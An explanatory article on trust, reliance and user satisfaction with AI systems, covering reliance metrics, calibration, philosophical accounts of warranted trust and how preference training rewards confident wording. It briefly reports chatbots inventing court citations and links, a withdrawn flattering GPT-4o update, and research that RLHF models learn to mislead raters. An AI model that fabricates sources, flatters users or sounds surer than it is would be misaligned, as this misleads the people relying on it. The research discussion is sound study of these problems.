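# Justified trust in AI systems and user satisfaction: why confident-sounding systems earn reliance they have not deserved

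## How trust, reliance and satisfaction differ and how each is measured

Researchers who study trust in automation examine when people depend on machines and whether they have good reason to. The field grew in the 1980s around computerised decision aids and nuclear power plants, and it now includes chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on enormous amounts of text to write fluent replies to almost any question. People can like such a system, trust it and act on its answers without knowing whether the answers are good. Liking, trusting and acting do not rise and fall together, so researchers measure them separately.

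In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators asked several chatbots about refunds for a bus journey in Portugal and judged the replies. One long reply pleased all of them, although its information about reimbursement was vague. Another reply cited train passengers' rights and the national railway's refund rules, and included a web link that the chatbot may have made up. Only one evaluator found that reply confusing or examined its sources in any detail. A traveller who liked the reply could easily have claimed a refund under the wrong rules.

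Unlike the evaluators, the attorneys in *Mata v. Avianca* had something at stake. A US federal court sanctioned them for submitting judicial decisions that an AI system had invented (Biswas and Lin, 2026, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a court brief with six such citations, which the lawyers had filed without knowing that the cases did not exist. A user can be satisfied with an answer without relying on it in this way.

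### The terms

Satisfaction is how pleased a user is with an answer or a system. Trust is harder to define. Lee and See (2004) reviewed the literature in *Trust in Automation* and found that researchers had defined it as an expectation, as a willingness to take a risk, and as the state of being exposed to what somebody else does. Lee and See distinguished these definitions using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour when circumstances allow. On their account, trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what a person needs when that person could be harmed if it did not. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output.

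Trust and reliance often go together, but other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they think little of.

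Trustworthiness is a property of the system and of the people who run it. It is how well the system does what people trust it to do in a given use, since a system can be excellent at arithmetic and poor at case law. Lee and See group information about trustworthiness into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether they intended the present use). Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence that the system is trustworthy for the use in question. Some writers, more strictly, call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single definition of appropriate trust in the field, so two studies that use the same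 word may have measured different things.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People rely on automation both too much and too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

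The crew's failure is an example of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them. It causes errors of commission, where someone follows a bad instruction, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the finding to early work on decision aids, in which users followed advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant.

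Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, named in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people took the role of a business school admissions officer and estimated how well real students had gone on to do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Others made the forecasts themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine a cash bonus. The model's estimates were worth $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38, yet people who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's. The model did better in what 83% of them saw, but as a group they were still among the least likely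 to choose it.

The same studies show how much attitudes and behaviour can differ. After watching the model, participants rated their confidence in it about the same as their confidence in the human forecaster, yet most of them put their money on the human. Participants also learned the true result after every forecast, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets no such feedback. An error that users don't notice is unlikely to put them off the chatbot.

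### What each measure records

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. This is reasonable evidence that the scales measure trust, but it doesn't show that users have judged a system well, because they can give a high score to a good system and to a bad one that happens to agree with them. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system when they should.

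Satisfaction is measured by star ratings, thumbs up, stated preferences and return visits. Most of these record a reaction at the moment of reading, before a wrong answer has had time to cause trouble. *GAUGE* (2026) compared such ratings with the outcomes of conversations in which AI agents had a task to complete for a simulated user. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated "satisfied" and in 57.3% of the whole sample. Because the sample was stratified, these figures do not estimate how often such agents fail in general, but within the sample a good rating did not help predict whether the agent had completed the task. Results were similar for ratings from a human panel and from language models. In a separate set of maths tutoring sessions, 38.7% of the conversations that people rated 8 out of 10 or higher were verifiably incorrect. Lower-rated sessions may have been worse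 still, so this figure alone does not show that the ratings were worthless, but it does show that a high rating is a weak guarantee of correctness.

Researchers measure reliance by observing what people do. In the standard two-step experiment, a participant first answers a question alone, then sees the system's advice and gives a final answer. Researchers can calculate several measures from this, and *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for most of them.

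- The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the system's. It counts people who had the same answer all along, and so did not rely on the system at all.
- The switch fraction looks only at questions where the participant's first answer differed from the advice, and takes the share on which they changed to match it. This isolates the influence of the advice but leaves out whether the advice was right.
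- Weight of advice does the same for numerical estimates. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75. Good advice and bad advice count alike here too.

To judge reliance, one has to separate the system's right outputs from its wrong ones. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that users accept, and underreliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Discrimination is how well users tell right outputs from wrong ones. It is calculated as the acceptance rate for right outputs minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

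Under these definitions, a participant who starts with a wrong answer, sees the system offer the same one and keeps it is counted as overrelying, even though the advice changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as unknowable whenever the first answer already matches the advice, and counts overreliance only when the user gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten used the broader definitions. Another ten used narrower measures of how often people who started out wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Overreliance rates from these two groups of studies are not directly comparable.

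### A worked example

In this invented example, a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its two interfaces, A and B, present the same answers differently. When users reject an answer, they answer the question themselves and are right half the time.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 10% |
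| Overreliance | 80% | 30% |
| Discrimination | 15 points | 60 points |
| Answers rejected | 8 | 22 |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 83% |

With A, users accept 76 right answers and reach the right answer on 4 of the 8 they reject, for a total of 80. With B, they accept 72 right answers and reach the right answer on 11 of the 22 they reject, for a total of 83. Users accept more of A's answers, 92 against 78, and may well like A more, since it so rarely leaves them with work to do. But A's users would also have got 80 right by accepting every answer unread.

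B's lead depends on how well users do unaided, because scepticism helps only when they have something better than the system to fall back on. If they got only 2 in 7 of the rejected questions right (about 29%), the two interfaces would tie, and below that A would lead.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a general formula for this. Let $p_H$ be the share of questions the user gets right alone, $p_{AI}$ the share the system gets right, $h$ the rate at which the user accepts right advice and $f$ the rate at which the user accepts wrong advice. Final accuracy is then

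$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-f) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,h.$$

The terms cover questions that the user and the system both get right, questions where a user who is right rejects wrong advice, and questions where a user who is wrong accepts right advice. With $p_H = 0.5$ and $p_{AI} = 0.8$, the formula gives 80% for A and 83% for B. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the user and the system make errors independently, but a question that is hard for one may well be hard for the other.

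The model behind the formula comes from signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish a signal from noise. It treats users' ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general readiness to accept advice. A design that makes users readier to accept advice will raise their acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Anyone who measures only how often users accept right advice will see an improvement, even if users are no better at telling the two apart.

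Interface A is plausible. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* covers an experiment in which 359 people could consult ChatGPT on reasoning and knowledge questions. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, a discrimination of 13 points. The 79.8% overreliance figure includes only questions on which participants chose to use the chatbot, so it leaves out people who distrusted the chatbot enough not to consult it.

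### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the same invented system printed "95% sure" beside every answer and got 80 of 100 right, it would be overconfident by 15 percentage points. Changing the label to "80% sure" would make the calibration perfect, but it wouldn't help users tell which 20 answers to doubt.

Now suppose the system prints "90% sure" beside 80 of the answers, of which 72 are right, and "40% sure" beside the other 20, of which 8 are right. It is still calibrated and its accuracy has not changed, but the labels are now useful. A user who accepts the 80 confident answers and works out the other 20 alone, getting the usual one in two right, finishes with 82 right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a less accurate system can leave its users better off than a more accurate one if its confidence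 better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Lee and See call a person's trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also define resolution, which is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A user who trusts a very capable system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right.

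### Where the measures stop working

Conversations with chatbots seldom fit the assumptions behind nearly everything above, that a question has a known answer and that the user either accepts or rejects the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to interpret the behavior of a user who accepts a chatbot's argument but ignores its recommendation. A single reply can also be partly right and partly wrong, and early suggestions can shape what the user asks later. For writing and coding, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the system's text remains in the final version. For personal advice, which has no answer key, they suggest looking at outcomes, if necessary days or weeks later. For fluent, persuasive answers, they propose planting errors in controlled studies and plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct.

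The experiments also differ from ordinary use. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers doing tasks for small payments, and in seven the "AI" was simulated. Transcripts of real chats avoid that problem, but they don't show what users do outside the chat. Biswas and Lin sorted users' replies in two large collections of conversations into accepting, checking and challenging, where "accepting" means carrying on without any visible check or objection. A user who looked the answer up elsewhere, found it correct and moved on would count as accepting, the same as one who never questioned it.

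## Arguments about when trust in an AI system is justified

Philosophers and engineers disagree about what evidence is enough to justify trust in an AI system. The disagreement is clearest when a system gives a right answer that the user had little reason to expect.

Suppose a medical chatbot tells everyone who sends it a photograph of a mole, in a few clear, friendly paragraphs, that the mole is harmless. If 20 of every 1,000 people who send photographs have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the chatbot is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 cancers. A man sends it a photograph of a new mole on his arm, believes the answer and doesn't see a doctor. His mole is in fact harmless. Most people would say that he was lucky. The main accounts of justified trust explain this differently, and under one of them it is hard to conclude that he was lucky at all.

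### Trust caused by trustworthiness

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust requires risk, so people can't trust a system when nothing depends on it. People trust a system in order to anticipate what it will do, and they accept that it could let them down. An experimenter who asks people whether they trust an AI on a trivial task, where they already know the answer, is therefore not measuring trust.

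On this account, people always trust a system to do something in particular. Jacovi and colleagues call this a contract, which can be explicit or implied, and they want developers to state it. A contract might be to give correct answers, protect privacy, or treat different groups equally. Trust also depends on context, since a model that classifies medical samples well may do badly on samples unlike those it learned from. The man with the mole needs the chatbot to warn him if a mole is dangerous. It can't do that, but he had no chance to find out because his mole was harmless.

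Even "trusting it to be correct" is less simple than it sounds. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions no more accurately than a coin flip, and an explanation of its behaviour that shows which kinds of case it usually gets right. Like an informative confidence label, the explanation helps users tell right answers from wrong ones without making the model more accurate.

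Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But the interface doesn't make the model accurate, and the user would trust a worse model behind the same interface just as much. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent and, by luck, nothing goes wrong.

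This suggests an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with something that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

How much a user's trust would change if the system's accuracy changed indicates how much of that trust is warranted. Suppose a man with a harmless mole trusts a chatbot that reassures him about it. If the chatbot were replaced with one that detects melanoma as well as a specialist, he would read much the same reassuring paragraphs and trust them just as much, so by this test his trust is not warranted.

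The test requires care, though. Suppose a patient trusts a chatbot because of a rigorous hospital trial, and an experimenter secretly damages the chatbot the next day. The patient's trust won't change, and someone applying the test naively would call it unwarranted. A fairer version would repeat the trial on the damaged chatbot and show the patient the new results before measuring trust again. Jacovi and colleagues themselves call methods for evaluating warranted trust underdeveloped.

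Philosophers have long applied similar tests to beliefs. Vardi and Sedoc trace two in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026). Robert Nozick asked whether a person would stop believing something in nearby circumstances where it was false. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson asked whether the belief could easily have been false. The man who believed a chatbot's reply that his mole was harmless fails Nozick's test, because he would have believed the same reply about a melanoma. He arguably comes closer to passing the second, since 98 of every 100 such moles are harmless, but those odds would be the same without the chatbot.

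According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust can come from how a system reasons, an intrinsic source, or from how it behaves, an extrinsic source. They give the example of a doctor, who may earn trust by citing respectable studies or through a long record of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust requires users to understand the system's real reasoning and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning for the task. A layperson may have no such idea, in which case even a perfectly simple model won't help. Chatbots add a further problem because, as Vardi and Sedoc note, their explanations don't always reflect the factors that drove their answers.

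Extrinsic trust is trust in an evaluation. An expert can vouch for the system, somebody can study its performance in use, or developers can run it on test cases with known answers. For that trust to be justified, the evaluation has to use accurate and representative data, conditions must not have changed much since, and the score must measure what users are trusting the system to do. The mole chatbot would score 98% for accuracy but zero if testers measured the share of melanomas it detected.

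### Reliable ways of judging

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe a version for algorithms called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's outputs if it produces scientifically sound ones more often than not, even if they don't understand how it works. This is attractive for large neural networks, which nobody fully understands. If a second model is used to explain the network, someone has to establish whether that model is accurate, and using a third model to explain the second raises the same problem.

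Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of evidence for an algorithm's reliability: how well it performs technically, whether its builders used sound science, and whether the relevant experts have examined and debated its results. Their example of expert debate is about baricitinib, a drug that an AI system had suggested as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might raise the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had proposed the drug then urged caution for those patients.

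The phrase "more often than not" is a problem because it lets a system count as reliable despite serious errors. Durán and Pozzi consider a generally reliable medical system that tells one cancer patient that he or she is healthy. The system still counts as reliable, but it is unclear whether doctors may go on relying on it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to a related objection from the philosopher Humphreys, who argued that egregious errors count against an algorithm however rare they are. The mole chatbot makes this objection hard to dismiss, because it is useless despite being right 98% of the time. A reliabilist can correctly reply that any competent technical review would expose the chatbot, but then trust depends on the review rather than on the 98% accuracy.

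In *Through the Sands of Time*, Ferrario (2023) focuses on the person judging the algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. Ferrario separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and treats people's views about a system's trustworthiness as credences, or degrees of confidence. A credence is justified if it comes from a method of assessing systems that tends to make perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness.

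Suppose a woman judges medical chatbots by how expert they sound. She tries ten and comes away 90% confident in each, but only three are right 90% of the time. The other seven are right 60% of the time. If she settles on one of the three good chatbots, her confidence in it will be accurate but still unjustified, because she was just as confident in the other seven. The man with the mole has the same problem. He judged the chatbot by one pleasant reply, a method that would rate both good and bad chatbots highly.

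Here the reliabilist account and Jacovi and colleagues' account mostly agree, but they differ on the well-funded company with the good interface. If good interfaces and good models nearly always went together, choosing by interface would be a reliable method, and a reliabilist could call the resulting trust justified. Jacovi and colleagues would still call it unwarranted. Even for the reliabilist, the trust would stay justified only as long as the correlation held. Clear, expert-sounding prose may once have been a fair sign that a writer had studied a subject carefully, but a chatbot can produce it about anything, including subjects on which it is wrong. Causal accounts are safer when such prose is easy to produce, because they don't depend on a correlation that it can break.

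Ferrario's account is also hard to apply. Designers can measure a system's actual trustworthiness before release, but afterwards it is generally unknown, so it is difficult to check whether anyone's way of judging the system works. Reliabilists also face the old problem of how broadly to describe the method. "Reading one reply" is a poor way to judge a chatbot, but "reading one reply from a chatbot that my dermatologist recommended" may be a good one. Both descriptions can fit the same act, so we need a reason for choosing one over the other.

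### Whose confidence, and how much

Engineers who certify aircraft or medical devices have to decide whether to approve them without waiting for a settled theory of justification. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the US nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, starts from that decision. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to allow its use in specified contexts. Whether a system is assured depends on whose confidence matters, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much the evidence supports. An assurance case sets out the arguments and evidence in writing, as safety and cybersecurity engineers routinely do.

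A test can support much less confidence in an AI system than its use requires. Suppose a regulator must be 95% confident that a mole chatbot misses fewer than 1 in 100 melanomas before approving it. If the chatbot detects all 100 melanomas in a test, the regulator can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 3 in 100. The chatbot would have to detect about 300 melanomas without a miss, however certain it sounds. If only 20 in 1,000 photographs from ordinary users show melanoma, testers would need to collect about 15,000 photographs, and the result would still hold only for people like those in the test.

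Different people also need different evidence, because they are making different decisions. Regulators decide whether to allow the chatbot, so they need its miss rate across the whole population, including the groups it serves worst, and proof that it complies with the law. A nurse who uses it in a clinic decides whether to accept a particular answer. The overall miss rate isn't enough to decide that, so the nurse needs to know which photographs the chatbot handles badly and what to do with them. The man with the mole decides whether to see a doctor. He can't evaluate a statistical report, so he probably needs to know that somebody competent has evaluated one, what the chatbot can't detect, and where to go if it is wrong.

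Tate warns that evidence which persuades one audience may be irrelevant to another. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers, but regulators could learn nothing about the aircraft from it. The evidence fails Jacovi and colleagues' test because the same relatives could have boarded a plane with a fault that nobody had found.

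Tate also argues that a system's trustworthiness depends partly on its users. A system must do its job well, avoid doing harm, and be something its intended users will reliably use correctly. Tate cites AI tools for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, the tools raised costs without finding more cancers, and some patients fared worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Even strong evidence about the model alone would not have revealed this difference between experiments and practice.

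The weakness of the assurance account is that it lets an authority decide, and the authority may accept a risk that falls on somebody else. A health service might decide that a chatbot which misses 1 melanoma in 50 saves enough appointments to be worth using, and a patient whose melanoma was missed might disagree. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that nobody with a stake in a system, including the public, can responsibly assume that its results are correct. That standard is demanding for a patient using a chatbot to check a mole, but he could meet it by relying on somebody else's assessment, as long as he has some reason to think that the assessor is competent and independent.

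### Confidence in a single answer

Health Education England's *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence*, guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), prefers the word "confidence" to "trust" because even a good system gives some bad answers. It treats trust as something a person either has or lacks, whereas confidence can vary from one answer to the next. More confidence is not always better, since a clinician may have good reason to regard a system as trustworthy and still have low confidence in one of its outputs because the patient's history or another test suggests a different answer.

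How much confidence does one answer deserve when nobody can look up the truth? A chatbot's own statement of confidence doesn't settle it. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a model can express high confidence in a recommendation and then reverse it when somebody asks again. They propose a "reliance certificate", which grades a single recommendation by trying to make the model change its mind:

- Someone asks the same question several times.
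- They ask it in ways that shouldn't matter, such as listing the options in a different order.
- They add details to the case. For the man, these might be his age, or the fact that the mole has grown.
- They move to broader or related cases.

A recommendation that fails either of the first two checks has no warrant. One that changes when details are added has "conditional" warrant, and one that changes only in broader or related cases has "basic" warrant. One that passes every check has "strong" warrant.

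Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificate on 100 prompts that asked for a choice between two options. In all seven models they tried, independent people agreed with one another more when the certificate was stronger, and the link was statistically significant in six. On another 40 prompts, which experts had graded beforehand, certificates were higher on average when the expert grades were higher. So the certificate seems to measure something useful, and it adds information that the models' stated confidence lacks.

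The certificate still measures stability, which is a much weaker reason to believe an answer than instability is to doubt it. The mole chatbot says "harmless" whatever anybody tells it, so its advice not to see a doctor would pass every check and earn a strong certificate. Vardi and Sedoc don't claim that their certificate matches the underlying warrant perfectly, and this is one way it can fail.

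### The objection that only people deserve trust

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger rejected the assumption behind all these arguments, that trusting an AI system makes sense. He belonged to the 52-member expert group that published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" for the European Commission in 2019, but he called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because he thought only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The excerpts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* also include his practical complaint that good AI would make an untrustworthy company or government better at behaving unethically. He thought talk of trustworthy AI served mainly to develop future markets.

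Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, lay out the argument that AI systems can't be trustworthy because they lack the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the people who trust them. They can't be untrustworthy either, any more than a number can have the wrong colour. The argument relies on a distinction between trust and mere reliance. One feels betrayed if a friend reveals a secret, but only disappointed if a car won't start.

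Most philosophers in this debate agree that trust is reliance plus something more, but disagree about what that is. Durán and Pozzi discuss an earlier proposal by Ferrario and colleagues that trust begins when a user stops monitoring the system. For example, a doctor checks a system's treatment advice for some months, finds it good and then stops checking. Critics reply that this is still reliance, only less careful. The proposal also leaves open when trust is justified, since by its definition the man with the mole, who never checked anything, trusted the chatbot as fully as anyone could.

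Zanotti and colleagues answer the objection differently. They treat trust in AI and trust in people as separate notions with a common core. In both, someone vulnerable relies on someone or something and wants more than competent performance. That means goodwill or a sense of obligation from a person, and fairness, respect for the user's autonomy, reasonable transparency and human oversight from an AI system. Their example is skin cancer detection, where some algorithms matched or beat human specialists in testing, yet some have performed significantly worse on dark skin. They think the word "reliable" is too narrow to cover such failings. In this instance the word seems adequate, since a system that fails on dark skin is unreliable for people with dark skin. Their point holds better for oversight and responsibility, which accuracy figures don't measure for any group.

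Other philosophers move trust from the machine to the people behind it. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, compares trusting AI to crossing a bridge, where one trusts its builders and maintainers. Joanna Bryson argues for the same approach, partly because companies could otherwise blame a system's autonomy for harm they caused. This view keeps responsibility with somebody who can bear it. Its weakness, as Durán and Pozzi observe, is that developers can't always foresee what a learning system will do. An honest and careful company can still release a bad mole detector. Philip Nickel takes a middle position, arguing that a doctor who gives an AI system some authority over a decision can expect it to work properly, but that its makers are obliged to make sure it does.

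Ferrario (2025) found it "somewhat disheartening" that the argument over reliance and trust was still going on. Part of that argument is about words. If trust is an expectation, as it was for Lee and See, a person can trust a chatbot without crediting it with goodwill. But Metzinger's objection still has force, because evidence about a model's accuracy doesn't show whether the company behind it will disclose faults, fix them or answer for the damage. The man with the mole needs both kinds of evidence and has neither.

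### Satisfaction as evidence

If good evidence is so hard for ordinary people to get, perhaps their own experience should count for more. Users see what happens after they take a system's advice, and they use it on real problems that test designers may not have anticipated. Jacovi and colleagues say that cases from actual use are the most realistic basis for evaluating a system. A thumbs-down often has a definite cause, such as code that won't run or directions to a shop that has closed. Ignoring dissatisfaction is also risky, because algorithm aversion can drive people away from a system that would serve them better. Tate counts too little trust as a failure, as well as too much, since a system can't help people who turn it off.

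Whether satisfaction is good evidence depends on whether users would be less satisfied if the answers were wrong. This is Jacovi and colleagues' test again, applied to ratings. Let $a$ be the share of a system's answers that are right, $s_R$ the share of users who are pleased with a right answer, and $s_W$ the share who are pleased with a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is right, given that the user is pleased with it, is

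$$\frac{a\,s_R}{a\,s_R + (1-a)\,s_W}.$$

Suppose that a system is right 80% of the time, an invented figure, about each of two kinds of question. Some users ask for a spreadsheet formula and try it at once. Others ask whether a daily supplement will protect their hearts.

| | Spreadsheet formula | Heart supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased with a right answer | 95% | 95% |
| Pleased with a wrong answer | 10% | 93% |
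| Chance the answer is right if the user is pleased | 97% | 80% |
| Chance the answer is wrong if the user is displeased | 82% | 26% |

For the formula, a thumbs-up raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 97%, and most thumbs-downs mark real errors. For the supplement, a thumbs-up adds almost nothing, because users can't tell a right answer from a wrong one when they rate it, and perhaps never will. More ratings wouldn't help, because they would only measure more precisely how much people like the answers. The conversations in *GAUGE*, where good ratings didn't help predict success, seem more like the supplement case.

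Satisfaction is good evidence when outcomes come quickly, users can see them, and users know that the answer caused them. It is also good evidence about qualities users can judge directly, such as whether a reply was clear, polite and fast. A developer who wants to know whether people find a chatbot confusing should ask its users. But it is a mistake to treat a rating of those qualities as a rating of accuracy.

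The worse of two systems can get higher ratings when users rate them before learning whether the answers were right. Suppose one chatbot calls every mole harmless, while another catches 19 of the 20 melanomas in every 1,000 photographs but also sends 100 people with harmless moles to a doctor. The second is far better, but it gives 119 people worrying news, 100 of them needlessly, while the first gives everyone good news. A company that chose between them by users' immediate ratings might well choose the first, much as OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 and soon had to withdraw it.

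A company could learn more by contacting the same users six months later and comparing the chatbot's answers with their medical records. But users who believed their moles were harmless would have had little reason to have them examined, so the records would be least complete for those whose melanomas the chatbot had missed.

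## Why systems trained on human approval sound surer than they are

Companies use people's ratings to train chatbots as well as to choose between finished ones. A developer collects judgements about which replies people prefer, then adjusts the model to produce more replies like those. If people prefer confident wording when they can't tell whether an answer is right, the model will learn confident wording. Tests that give credit only for right answers also encourage it.

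### How preference training works

In the first stage, pretraining, developers have a language model learn to predict the next word of a text. They then give it examples of good replies to imitate, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually comes next. For a tenant's question about how long a landlord has to return a deposit, it might go like this:

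1. The model writes two replies. One is "Your landlord has 30 days." The other is "It's often 30 days, but I'm not sure about your area, so check the local rules."
2. A rater picks the better reply, perhaps within a few minutes and with no knowledge of tenancy law.
3. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every reply a score.
4. The chatbot writes new replies to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

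If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two replies, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%.

Developers would rather reward correct answers, but finding out what is correct may take several experts with unlimited time, so they settle for raters' quick judgements. Even those are too expensive to collect for every reply, so the chatbot learns from the reward model's predictions of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses. If raters tend to overlook subtle errors in assertive replies, the reward model will probably score such replies highly too. Developers can also use reactions from ordinary users, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up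 data in its 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

A rater who can't check the deposit rule can still judge how the reply sounds. A toy model with invented numbers shows when judging replies by their sound favours confident wording.

Users check a share $v$ of answers. A confident answer is right with probability $p$, and users who check it approve of it only if it is right. Users who don't check approve of confident answers at rate $c$. They approve of hedged answers at rate $h$, whether or not they check. Confident wording therefore earns more approval than hedging when

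$$vp + (1-v)c > h.$$

Suppose the system has only a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, so $p = 0.3$, and let $c = 0.9$ and $h = 0.5$. The left side is then $0.9 - 0.6v$, which falls to 0.5 when $v$ is two thirds. Users would have to check more than two thirds of answers before hedging earned more approval than answering confidently, even though the confident answer is wrong 70% of the time.

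| Share of answers checked | Approval of a confident answer that is right 30% of the time | Hedging pays if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | never |
| 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 42% | 40% |
| 100% | 30% | 50% |

When users check fewer than 44% of answers, a confident answer earns more approval than a hedged one, even if it is certain to be wrong. A system may also learn to hedge about spreadsheet formulas, which users can test immediately, but to sound sure about heart supplements, which they cannot.

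Besides more checking, another remedy is for raters to approve of hedged answers more often. If they did so 80% of the time instead of 50%, hedging would earn more approval than confidence in the 30% case as soon as users checked more than one answer in six. But a system that earned approval for every hedge might hedge everything, and users would learn nothing from its hedges. The model leaves out the possibility that confident wording makes people less likely to check, which would strengthen the pressure to sound sure.

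### Raters' bias against hedges

The toy model assumes that raters who don't check answers prefer confident ones to hedged ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) first measured how models expressed doubt, then looked for this preference. They asked nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using 49 differently worded prompts. They ran the models between June and November 2023, so the results describe systems now several generations old.

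The models almost never said how sure they were unless the prompt asked them to. When it did, they said so more often, but six of the nine used confident phrases such as "I'm certain" significantly more than hedges. Answers with confident phrases were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for hedged answers. Confident answers were therefore more reliable than hedged ones, but a user who took "I'm certain" literally would have been badly misled.

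Zhou and colleagues then compared models from different stages of training. Among the GPT-3 models, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions hedged more often than they used confident phrases, while the version with preference training did the reverse. LLaMA-2 models also shifted from hedges towards confident phrases between the pretrained and finished chat versions.

To find out why, the researchers tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each paired with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones -1.86. By the formula above, the 2.68-point gap between confident and hedged openings predicts that raters would choose the confident one about 94% of the time. However, the reward model was trained on complete replies, so it may score fragments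 oddly.

The human choices behind that reward model showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the replies raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore preferred plain statements to both hedged and confident ones. That preference is enough to produce a system that sounds sure, because users in the same study relied on plain statements about as readily as on confident ones.

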